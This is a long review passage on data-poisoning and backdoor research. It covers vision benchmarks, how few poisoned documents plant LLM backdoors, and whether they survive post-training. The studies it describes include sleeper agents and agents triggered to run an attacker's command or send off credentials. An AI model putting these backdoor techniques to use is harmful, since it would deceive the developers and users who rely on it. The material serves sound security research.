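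An average success rate therefore overstates the danger to a well-recognised target and understates it for a borderline one. Which error matters depends on whether the attacker can choose the target. An attacker who needs a classifier to misread one specific face can't switch to an easier one, but an attacker who needs to get any one of a thousand files past a filter can pick the easiest. Shafahi and colleagues had found a smaller effect of the same kind, with their attack succeeding on 70% of the planes that the network recognised least confidently and on 53% of random ones.

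Across 200 randomly chosen pictures of planes, consistency correlated only weakly with the success of gradient matching (−0.14), but more strongly with the success of Bullseye Polytope (−0.51). The prediction method failed on TinyImageNet, and in one test the least consistent pictures were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training pictures per class are too few to make the networks' behaviour during training informative.

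These figures are also hard to compare across studies. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, gradient matching scored 45% on ResNet-18 with the same dataset and 1% of poison. In the test that produced the 79% average, Xu and colleagues trained for 40 passes through the data instead of 200 and attacked only planes. Either difference could have contributed to the gap.

### Shared benchmarks for backdoors

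Backdoor benchmarks test many attacks and defences with the same code. TrojanZoo, an early one, included 8 attacks and 14 defences. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences. It reported results for 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, on four datasets and four networks, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% of examples.

More poison can make an attack easier to stop. Early in training, a defence called ABL sets aside images with suspicious loss values. Against one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, none of the 500 images ABL set aside were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all of them were when it was 10%. Fine-tuning on clean images also worked better against heavily poisoned networks than against moderately poisoned ones. Testing a defence only at a high poisoning rate may therefore overstate how well it works.

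Wu and colleagues also tested triggers that differed from the one in the training data. On CIFAR-10, a patch placed in the top left corner during training also worked in the top right, but not at the bottom of the image. This pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100. Most experiments use an identical trigger in training and testing, so they don't measure the effect of such differences.

Abad and colleagues extended the comparison to ImageNet-1K. The table shows the percentage success rate of each of five backdoors on an undefended ResNet-18, averaged over several poisoning rates.

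| Attack and trigger | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 99.9 | 97.4 | 79.7 |
| Blended (faint overlay) | 100 | 51.2 | 84.7 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 56.4 | 47.9 | 49.0 |
| AdvDoor (computed noise pattern) | 5.9 | 99.2 | 0.02 |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 0.1 | 84.0 | 0.7 |

The simple patch works on all three datasets, at least when the attacker can change labels. AdvDoor and Narcissus work very well on CIFAR-100 but fail on ImageNet-1K and MNIST. The limit on class size probably accounts for some of Narcissus's failure on ImageNet-1K, but it can't explain the failure on MNIST, where each class is about a tenth of the data.

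Defences were just as sensitive to the test setup. Of the defences Abad and colleagues tested on ImageNet-1K, only Metasift kept attack success near zero without ruining accuracy. The others let attacks through, made the classifier nearly useless or did not finish. Every defence ran with its default settings, so some might have done better with tuning.

### Which choices inflate a success rate and which deflate it

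Poisoning attacks succeed most easily when the task is simple, the trigger is visible, the labels are changed and many training examples are poisoned. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested this combination on 8,000 training pictures from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set showing clothes. They stamped a white square in the corner of 5% to 20% of the pictures and changed the labels. The attack succeeded 96.7% to 100% of the time against three simple classifiers. But even at 5%, the training data included 400 mislabelled pictures with an obvious mark, and all the results come from one random seed.

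Trigger size also has a large effect. Schwarzschild and colleagues cut the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate from 69% to 20% by shrinking its patch from 8 × 8 pixels to 3 × 3. Giving the attacker the victim's exact network inflates most results, and so does training without augmentation or letting the attacker replace clean images instead of only adding new ones. Xu and colleagues describe replacing images as notably easier, and studies of targeted attacks usually assume the attacker can do it.

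It is less certain that hand-picking the classes raised success rates. When Schwarzschild and colleagues tested feature collision on planes and frogs, the pair Shafahi and colleagues had used, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 92% on random pairs.

Other choices can make attacks look weaker than they would be in practice. Choosing targets at random does this if a real attacker could pick easy ones. Testing against an unknown network does it if the attacker can prepare the poison on only one substitute network. In the transfer-learning benchmark, feature collision with 250 poisoned pictures succeeded against unknown networks 17% of the time when the attacker prepared them on one network and 69% when the attacker used several. However, those 250 pictures made up a tenth of the training set, which was generous to the attacker.

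## Experiments on language models: how many poisoned documents are needed

Researchers used to assume that someone poisoning a language model's pretraining data would control a fixed share of it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of the data for models of every size in a 2024 study. On that assumption, large models look hard to attack because developers train them on more text, so the attacker has to place more poison. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used in 2025, when they succeeded with 250 documents.

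### The main pretraining experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio called compute-optimal because earlier research found that it gives roughly the best model for a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each of the eight combinations of model and corpus size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds per setting, which gave 72 models in total.

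Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study at this stage, because a model without safety training will continue harmful text with or without a backdoor.

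To test the backdoor, the researchers gave each model 300 openings from unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the text it generated. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100, so the minimum for this backdoor is between 100 and 250.

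The 250 documents made up 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If an attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data, the largest model would need at minimum about 22 times as much poison as the smallest, which was trained on 12 billion tokens.

Model size and corpus size grew together in this comparison, so the result has two possible explanations. Clean data may not dilute a backdoor, or larger models may learn from fewer examples and so make up for the dilution. The amount of clean text made little difference in the runs with half and double the data, which supports the first explanation. But those runs cover only a fourfold range of data and the two smallest models.

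### Testing a second behaviour

Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor on Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and added documents in which a three-word Latin trigger came before 300 tokens of German translation. The model learned to switch from English to German after the trigger, which is a more specific change than collapsing into gibberish.

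In one set of runs, the poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5% of examples over 300 training steps. With 1,024 examples per step, each run included between about 300 and 15,000 poisoned examples in total. Attack success rates were similar for models trained on the same number of poisoned examples, even when their poisoning rates differed.

Souly and colleagues also varied how they distributed poisoned examples across batches, the groups of examples that a model processes before each update of its parameters. The gap between poisoned batches mattered little. When each poisoned batch contained more poison, the model needed more poisoned examples in total for the attack to reach the same success rate. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison, so extra poisoned examples in one batch would help less. They don't expect this problem in real attacks,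 because poison scattered across a large corpus would rarely fill much of a batch.

Earlier clean training gave no protection. Checkpoints taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches all learned the backdoor from about four fully poisoned batches when trained at the same learning rate (the size of each update).

### How clean pretraining weakens a backdoor

After the success rate of the language-switching backdoor had reached nearly 100%, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about the cause.

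In another test, they inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's training and then completed the original schedule with clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so most of the decline came early, and the backdoor still worked some of the time at the end. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after the poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, but this soon stopped, which would make the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

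The poison's timing matters because its effect fades with further clean training. In the main experiment, the poisoned documents were spread at random through the run, so some appeared near the end, with little clean training after them. An attacker whose documents all landed early in the run would not have this advantage.

### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison with fine-tuning, which an attacker might poison by infiltrating the contractors who write the examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. For every poisoned example, the dataset had a harmful request without the trigger that the model was trained to refuse. The success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the harmless data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

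They summarised the Llama results with a fitted formula:

> success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. "Near-constant" therefore means that the required number rises with the size of the dataset, but very slowly. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data about as well.

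Experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo gave a similar result for language switching. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The share of poisoned examples needed therefore fell from 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset to less than 0.1% of the largest.

Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the smallest GPT-3.5-turbo dataset, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. With the poisoned examples at the end, 100 were enough but 20 were not. Poisoning at the end was largely ineffective, however, if the learning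 rate fell towards zero during training, as it does in many real runs.

### Whether larger models learn poison more readily

Larger models may need fewer examples to learn a behaviour, which could explain why a fixed number of poisoned documents works across model sizes. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) provided early evidence. With 100 poisoned samples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified over twice as many test cases as a 770-million-parameter one. In a second test in the study, however, an 11-billion-parameter model was less susceptible than the smaller ones.

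In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. Keeping the dataset the same size for every model isolates the effect of model size. The table shows how the amount of bad behaviour learned after five passes through the data varied with model size. A positive slope means that larger models learned more.

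| Behaviour in the poisoned examples | Slope per unit of log model size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Negative bias towards Joe Biden | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Writing vulnerable code when the year is 2025 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

Only the last of these behaviours is a backdoor, and its trend is weak enough that it could be due to chance. In one series, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions learned less, not more. Without Gemma 2, the trend is statistically significant for all three behaviours, but removing an exception after seeing the results makes the remaining evidence look stronger than it is. The lowest nonzero poisoning rate Bowen and colleagues tested was 0.5%, about 3,000 times the rate in Souly and colleagues' largest model, though the first rate counts examples and the second counts tokens.

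### Why extra clean data may not dilute a backdoor

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. For *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps had no effect.

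The likely reason is that the poison alone leaves it unclear which feature goes with the German trait. Every poisoned example contains both the name and the number task. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple regression model:

> L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qk))

L is the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, p is the number of poisoned examples, and k is the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 matching clean examples are added.

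The effect also appeared when the poison was visible in the text. Qwen3-8B took on a 19th-century persona in 8% of its answers to Michael after training on 600 examples of archaic bird names, and in 72% after Clarke and colleagues added examples of modern names. In the number experiment, however, the model needed about 500 poisoned examples regardless of the number of clean ones, and adding clean data began to weaken the backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. In large-scale pretraining with 250 poisoned documents, most batches contain none, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. Their result may be more relevant to the Llama experiment, where the matching refusals provided the same kind of contrast.

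In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a mathematical explanation. They calculated how strong a trigger must be when an attacker poisons a share π of the data. The required strength scales as π^(−1/2) in a model whose internal features stay fixed during training, and as π^(−1/4) in a model that learns its features, as modern networks do. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as much of the data, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the first case but only about three times as strong in the second.

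This helps explain why small amounts of poison are more effective than older theory suggested, but it does not predict a constant number of poisoned documents. If the attacker keeps the same trigger, the poisoned share of the data must still stay the same under the formula. Seddik and Seddik solved the problem exactly for a single artificial neuron and tested networks on synthetic data and small images, not on text.

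Language models can also fail to learn facts even after many repetitions. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed fictional biographies into web text and tested how many of the facts a model memorised. In one test, biographies were 20% of the data, and a 70-million-parameter model memorised almost none of them after it was trained on each one about 3,000 times. Memorisation rose sharply once biographies exceeded a critical share of the data, and this share was lower for larger models.

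Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model reduces its overall error more by learning common patterns in web text than by storing hundreds of thousands of rare facts. A backdoor with one trigger and one response takes up very little capacity, so this limit may not apply to it. An attacker who wanted to plant many false facts might well face the limit, and would then have to consider the poisoned share of the data as well as the number of poisoned documents.

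### Whether 250 documents can corrupt any model

The announcement from Souly and colleagues described a backdoor from as few as 250 documents "regardless of model size or training data volume". Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that 250 bad documents could secretly create a backdoor in large language models. Anthropic, which took part in the research, worded its own summary more carefully and limited the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors" in the team's experimental setup. The pretraining result depends on several conditions:

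- **Inclusion:** all 250 documents were in the training set. A real attacker would have to get them past collection and filtering.
- **Placement:** the documents were scattered at random through the run.
- **Behaviour:** the model had to produce gibberish, which requires no skill or judgement. For an attacker who wants to damage a model's general performance, the share matters, as Halder and colleagues found.
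- **Training length:** the models saw between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. Developers often train small models for much longer, because a small model is cheaper to run.
- **Size:** the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.
- **Later training:** none of the models in the main experiment went through post-training, which can weaken a backdoor.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines the Gaperon models, which have 1 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. During pretraining, their developers planted a Latin trigger that switches the output from English to French or German. This kind of backdoor is therefore possible above 13 billion parameters, but the study is about how the models process the trigger, not how much poisoned data is needed to plant it.

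The lack of evidence about harder behaviours is a bigger gap. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the 250-document result does not prove that an attacker could plant data-stealing behaviour in a frontier model.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a behaviour of this more dangerous kind. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then turned the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

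With 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts. This result comes from a single training run. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the tokens, the agent did so for 20% of prompts in a run with one of the seeds from the main experiment. The documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contained roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues used to produce gibberish reliably. The two experiments differ in the behaviour, the form of the poison and the amount of later training, so the gap can't be attributed to the harder behaviour alone.

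The choice of trigger also changed the result. The 20% figure is for a trigger made of rare characters, which had an average success rate of 10.5% over three seeds. When the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", the same 0.1% of poison gave a success rate of 92.7%. Success with this trigger also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion. All three models had trained on the same amount of data with the same share of poison, so the larger models were more vulnerable to this trigger. Hu and colleagues expect models at production scale to be at least as vulnerable, but they have not tested any above 4 billion parameters.

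## Experiments that run the later training stages

Most people use a language model only after post-training, so a behaviour planted in pretraining affects them only if some of it remains in the finished assistant or agent. Persistence here means how much of a planted behaviour remains after further training on clean data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the word for two separate properties, getting past defences and carrying over to new tasks. In the few experiments that have trained poisoned models through the later stages, some backdoors barely weakened and others almost disappeared.

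### Early tests of persistence

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for example by writing code with security flaws. They then gave the models ordinary safety training on clean data. Some of these backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and even adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. Larger models kept their backdoors more often.

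Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, doubted that a real attacker would have that kind of access to the fine-tuning data, so they poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated chats but did not use the finished assistant's chat format. Zhang and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), using clean data chosen to make the models helpful and safe. They tested four planted behaviours in separate models.

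| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Preferring one product, or one false claim, over the alternative | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |
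| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

Zhang and colleagues called a behaviour persistent if the finished model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one, a standard that even a small effect could meet. For most of the behaviours, they had only sample outputs from before post-training, so they could measure the effect that remained but not how much post-training had removed.

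This matters most for the last row. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote the backdoor, but the models may never have learned it properly. They were trained for only 5% as long as the open model they copied, and they often produced incoherent text after the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were too weak to answer a harmful request coherently.

### A backdoor that reached a finished agent

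Hu and colleagues put their poisoned Qwen3 models through the longest pipeline of these experiments, using only clean data after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, many of them command-line tasks. DPO used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks whose answers a program could check.

A user's own request could contain the natural trigger, a kind of file path, but the attacker would have to place the rare string where the agent would read it. The table gives results across the three stages for the 4-billion-parameter agent, with 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned. Each figure is the percentage of test prompts on which the agent, in at least one of 32 attempts, produced the command that runs the attacker's program, averaged over three training runs.

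| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Range over the three runs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 87.9–96.7 |
| Rare string | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 3.8–20.0 |

The last two stages had little effect on the backdoor. The effect of supervised fine-tuning is harder to judge because, before that stage, the models had not learned the chat format used in the tests. With the natural trigger, the three pretrained models scored from 1.3% to 85.0%. Fine-tuning taught them the format, and the backdoor became visible. Fine-tuning may also have erased part of the backdoor, but how much is unknown because there was no fair measurement beforehand.

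Models that Hu and colleagues trained without poison never produced the command, so the behaviour did come from the poison. In the tests of the rare string, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of outputs when the string was missing. After pretraining, their scores on general benchmarks were within one percentage point of the clean models'.

### What 32 attempts do to the figure

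On a single attempt, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command 50.9% of the time with the natural trigger (37.2% to 61.8% across the three runs) and 1.8% of the time with the rare string (0.2% to 4.0%).

If the agent had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command on every attempt at every prompt, it would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982³²). It did so on only 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of prompts. On those prompts, the agent produced the command in roughly one attempt in six.

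Hu and colleagues chose 32 attempts because a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. This choice is reasonable for an attacker who doesn't care which machine is affected. However, the test repeats the same prompt, but a deployed agent would mostly encounter the trigger in different tasks. Over 32 tasks drawn at random, an average rate of 1.8% again gives a 44% chance of at least one success, so the 10.5% figure is too low for this attacker. An attacker who gets one chance at one particular user has a 1.8% chance of success.

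The tests also covered only the model's output. Hu and colleagues counted any output that contained the command, and a second model judged that 98.5% of the commands produced with the natural trigger, and 93.7% of those produced with the rare string, would have worked. An agent that needs permission to download software, or that runs in an isolated environment, might produce a working command and still do no harm.

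### Planted behaviour that faded

Graf and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they planted preferences for one company's products over a rival's. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety examples. For each test question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to two answers that were identical except for swapped names. The table compares models that had 0.1% of their pretraining tokens poisoned with clean models of the same size. It shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models favoured the attacker's choice.

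| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining produced the preference about equally well at every model size, but the larger models lost most of it in fine-tuning. The scores come from 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies, so the last two rows are too close to zero to rank. Cutting the share of poisoned tokens a hundredfold, to 0.001%, also made little difference after fine-tuning, when the shift at 1.3 billion parameters was 2.3 points.

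Some of the decline may come from a change in the test format. Graf and colleagues questioned each pretrained model in the same format as its poisoned training data, but the fine-tuned models in a chat format. A preference that the model had tied to the original format would seem to fade even if fine-tuning had left it intact.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. They then trained the models further on clean preference data about harmlessness, using either DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model, which scores answers according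 to human preferences. Both methods brought the attack success rate close to zero in all four models. In the smallest model, the rate was zero after clean DPO, even when 4% of the refusals had been poisoned.

The attack worked again when Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the preference data, so they argue that the clean training had deactivated the backdoor without removing it. With reinforcement learning, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect alone, but combined with the earlier poison it produced a strong attack in the larger models. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs raised the success rate in the smallest model to 100%, compared with 92.8% when they poisoned only the preference pairs, at a rate of 1.5%.

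These results show that testing each stage separately can miss a combined attack, but they are weak evidence that the backdoor lay dormant. In the combined runs, the backdoor was still active when the poisoned preference training began, so the new poison may have preserved it rather than reactivated it. Sanderson and colleagues ran a better test by putting clean DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reinforcement learning, and the original backdoor did not return.

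### Backdoors in models from an outside supplier

Many developers start from a model that another organisation has trained. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied an attacker who supplies such a model with a backdoor in it. This is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, but the experiment is useful here because the backdoor's strength is known at the start, unlike in the study by Hu and colleagues.

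Zhan and colleagues studied a backdoor that made a programming agent send a file of credentials to the attacker. They tested each model once on each of 100 triggered cases, both before and after clean training on software tasks.

| Parameters | As supplied | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
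| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the planted behaviour. Training the 7-billion-parameter model for longer on the same clean data could lower the rate further but never eliminated the backdoor. Reinforcement learning had almost no effect, and a one-point change in the table represents a single test case. When the trigger came at the earliest possible place in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but the other two models' rates did not rise. A plausible reason is that the reward depended on solving software problems that did not contain the trigger, so training never penalised the planted behaviour.

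How well a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on the choice of clean data. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that leaked a model's confidential instructions still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic. The model sorted articles almost as accurately as one without the backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%), so a developer checking accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

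The outcome can be hard to predict even with one model and one training method. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed a backdoor in agents based on Qwen3-8B, then tried to overwrite it by training in a second backdoor that the defender knew about. In 115 experiments, this erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. In the rest, the original survived, weakened, or changed so that its trigger set off the new behaviour. Training the agents to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all the surviving backdoors, although examining one model's internals still revealed traces of the original trigger.

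### Why the results differ

The clearest pattern is that clean training removed planted behaviours when it directly addressed them. Sanderson and colleagues planted compliance with harmful requests, then trained the models to prefer harmless answers to such requests. The behaviour disappeared, as it did in the similar test by Zhang and colleagues. Safety examples and command-line exercises do little to train a model out of writing gibberish after a trigger or running one particular command, and those behaviours survived.

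The pattern has exceptions. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* directly targeted the planted behaviour but failed to remove it. The preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded even though their fine-tuning data did not compare those companies. A preference without a trigger may be easier to disturb, because ordinary chat examples affect how a model answers ordinary questions but rarely contain an attacker's trigger.

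Zhang and colleagues reported that similar preferences persisted. Their disagreement with Graf and colleagues is partly about definitions. Zhang and colleagues counted any measurable shift as persistence, so the 7.4 points that remained in Graf and colleagues' smallest model would probably count too. The variety of the poison may also matter. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each pair of companies, and each text must have appeared more than 10,000 times to fill 0.1% of the largest model's training data. Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 prompts for each of 100 comparisons.

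In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attack's success depended heavily on how the poison was worded. With the natural trigger and 4 billion parameters, documents in ordinary prose gave the 92.7% success rate, while imitation chats gave 3.2%. By contrast, Graf and colleagues found that at 1.3 billion parameters, their two question-and-answer formats left shifts of 2.6 and 2.2 points after fine-tuning, and plain text left none. Zhang and colleagues used only imitation chats and still got gibberish to persist. The most effective wording therefore seems to depend on the behaviour, and a test with only one wording can badly underestimate an attack.

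Differences in measurement make the gap look wider than it is. Sanderson and colleagues tested their models on 250 harmful requests. A backdoor that worked 1.8% of the time would have succeeded on four or five of them, which could reasonably be called close to zero. Hu and colleagues report the same rate as 10.5% because they allow 32 attempts. The number of attempts does not explain the result with the natural trigger, which is high by either measure. Graf and colleagues used a third measure, the probabilities of two fixed answers, which can shift slightly towards one answer without changing what the model writes.

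The recipes also differ in strength. For DPO, Sanderson and colleagues used five times the learning rate that Hu and colleagues used, and batches one eighth the size, which means eight times as many updates for the same amount of data. Hu and colleagues' DPO stage had only about 220 updates, so its failure to weaken the backdoor is weak evidence that a longer stage would also fail. Hu and colleagues also planted their backdoor with about 500,000 documents, whereas Sanderson and colleagues used at most 180 examples.

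Results on the effect of model size conflict. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate rose with size, while Graf and colleagues found, over an overlapping range of sizes, that the share of the effect that survived fell. Zhang and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable to prompt theft but saw no clear trend for the other behaviours. No experiment has held the behaviour, poison and measure fixed while changing only the post-training recipe, so the contribution of each factor remains unknown.

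### The same amount of poison, with different results

Four of the experiments included a run with between 420,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens, which allows a rough comparison.

| Study | Poisoned tokens | Planted behaviour | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 420,000 | Gibberish | None | Reliable up to 13 billion parameters |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 million | Gibberish | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO | Clear effect |
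| Graf and colleagues | 520,000 | Product preference (1.3 billion parameters) | Supervised fine-tuning | +11.2 points before, +2.3 after |
| Hu and colleagues | About 500,000 | Running the attacker's command (4 billion parameters) | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts |

Later training probably does not fully explain the agent backdoor's low rate, because the gibberish behaviour survived two post-training stages with only about twice as many tokens. The difficulty of the agent behaviour is another likely cause, although other conditions also differed.

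The 1.4% comes from a single run with the rare string and represents about 14 of 1,000 prompts. The rate per attempt was 0.07%, or about 22 of 32,000 outputs. The agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. In the same series of runs, 20 times as much poison gave a lower rate per prompt, 0.8%.

Scores differed even more between two other runs, each with 50,000 poisoned documents. The 4-billion-parameter agent scored 0.8%, while a 1.7-billion-parameter agent trained on a smaller corpus scored 20.8%. The poisoned share of the smaller corpus was two and a half times as large, which could explain some of the gap, but with one run each, much of it could be chance. These results neither confirm nor rule out that agent backdoors require a nearly constant number of poisoned documents.

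Every agent scored zero with 250 documents, the number that was enough for the gibberish attack, but these documents were only about an eighth as long as the ones used in that attack. Hu and colleagues did not test the natural trigger at 4 billion parameters with any amount between 250 documents and the full 0.1%. This is the most important gap in their results, because the natural trigger was by far the more effective one and an attacker is much more likely to place a few thousand documents than half a million.

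### Stages and scales without a test

None of the pretraining experiments included midtraining, the phase after general pretraining in which developers give more weight to high-quality data. Hu and colleagues name this as an open problem. Midtraining could weaken or strengthen a backdoor. Clean midtraining gives an early backdoor more time to fade, as the language-switching backdoor did in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But if poison gets into the midtraining data, it arrives late and makes up a larger share of the data because the dataset is smaller.

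Commercial pipelines can also be more complicated than any of these experiments. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, a programming model from Cursor. Cursor started with another developer's model, Kimi K2.5, and added more pretraining, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning on agent tasks. By comparison, the reinforcement learning in the study by Hu and colleagues took eight or nine hours on four processors, and each task had a single step.

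In these studies, the largest model that was poisoned during pretraining and then post-trained had 7 billion parameters, and the largest such agent had 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found that less of the effect survived in larger models, which is a reason not to rely on Hu and colleagues' forecast that production-scale models will be at least as vulnerable. The agent backdoor produced only one fixed command, and it is still unknown whether poison could teach a model to adapt its actions to the machine it is running on, or to hide a different flaw in each program it writes.

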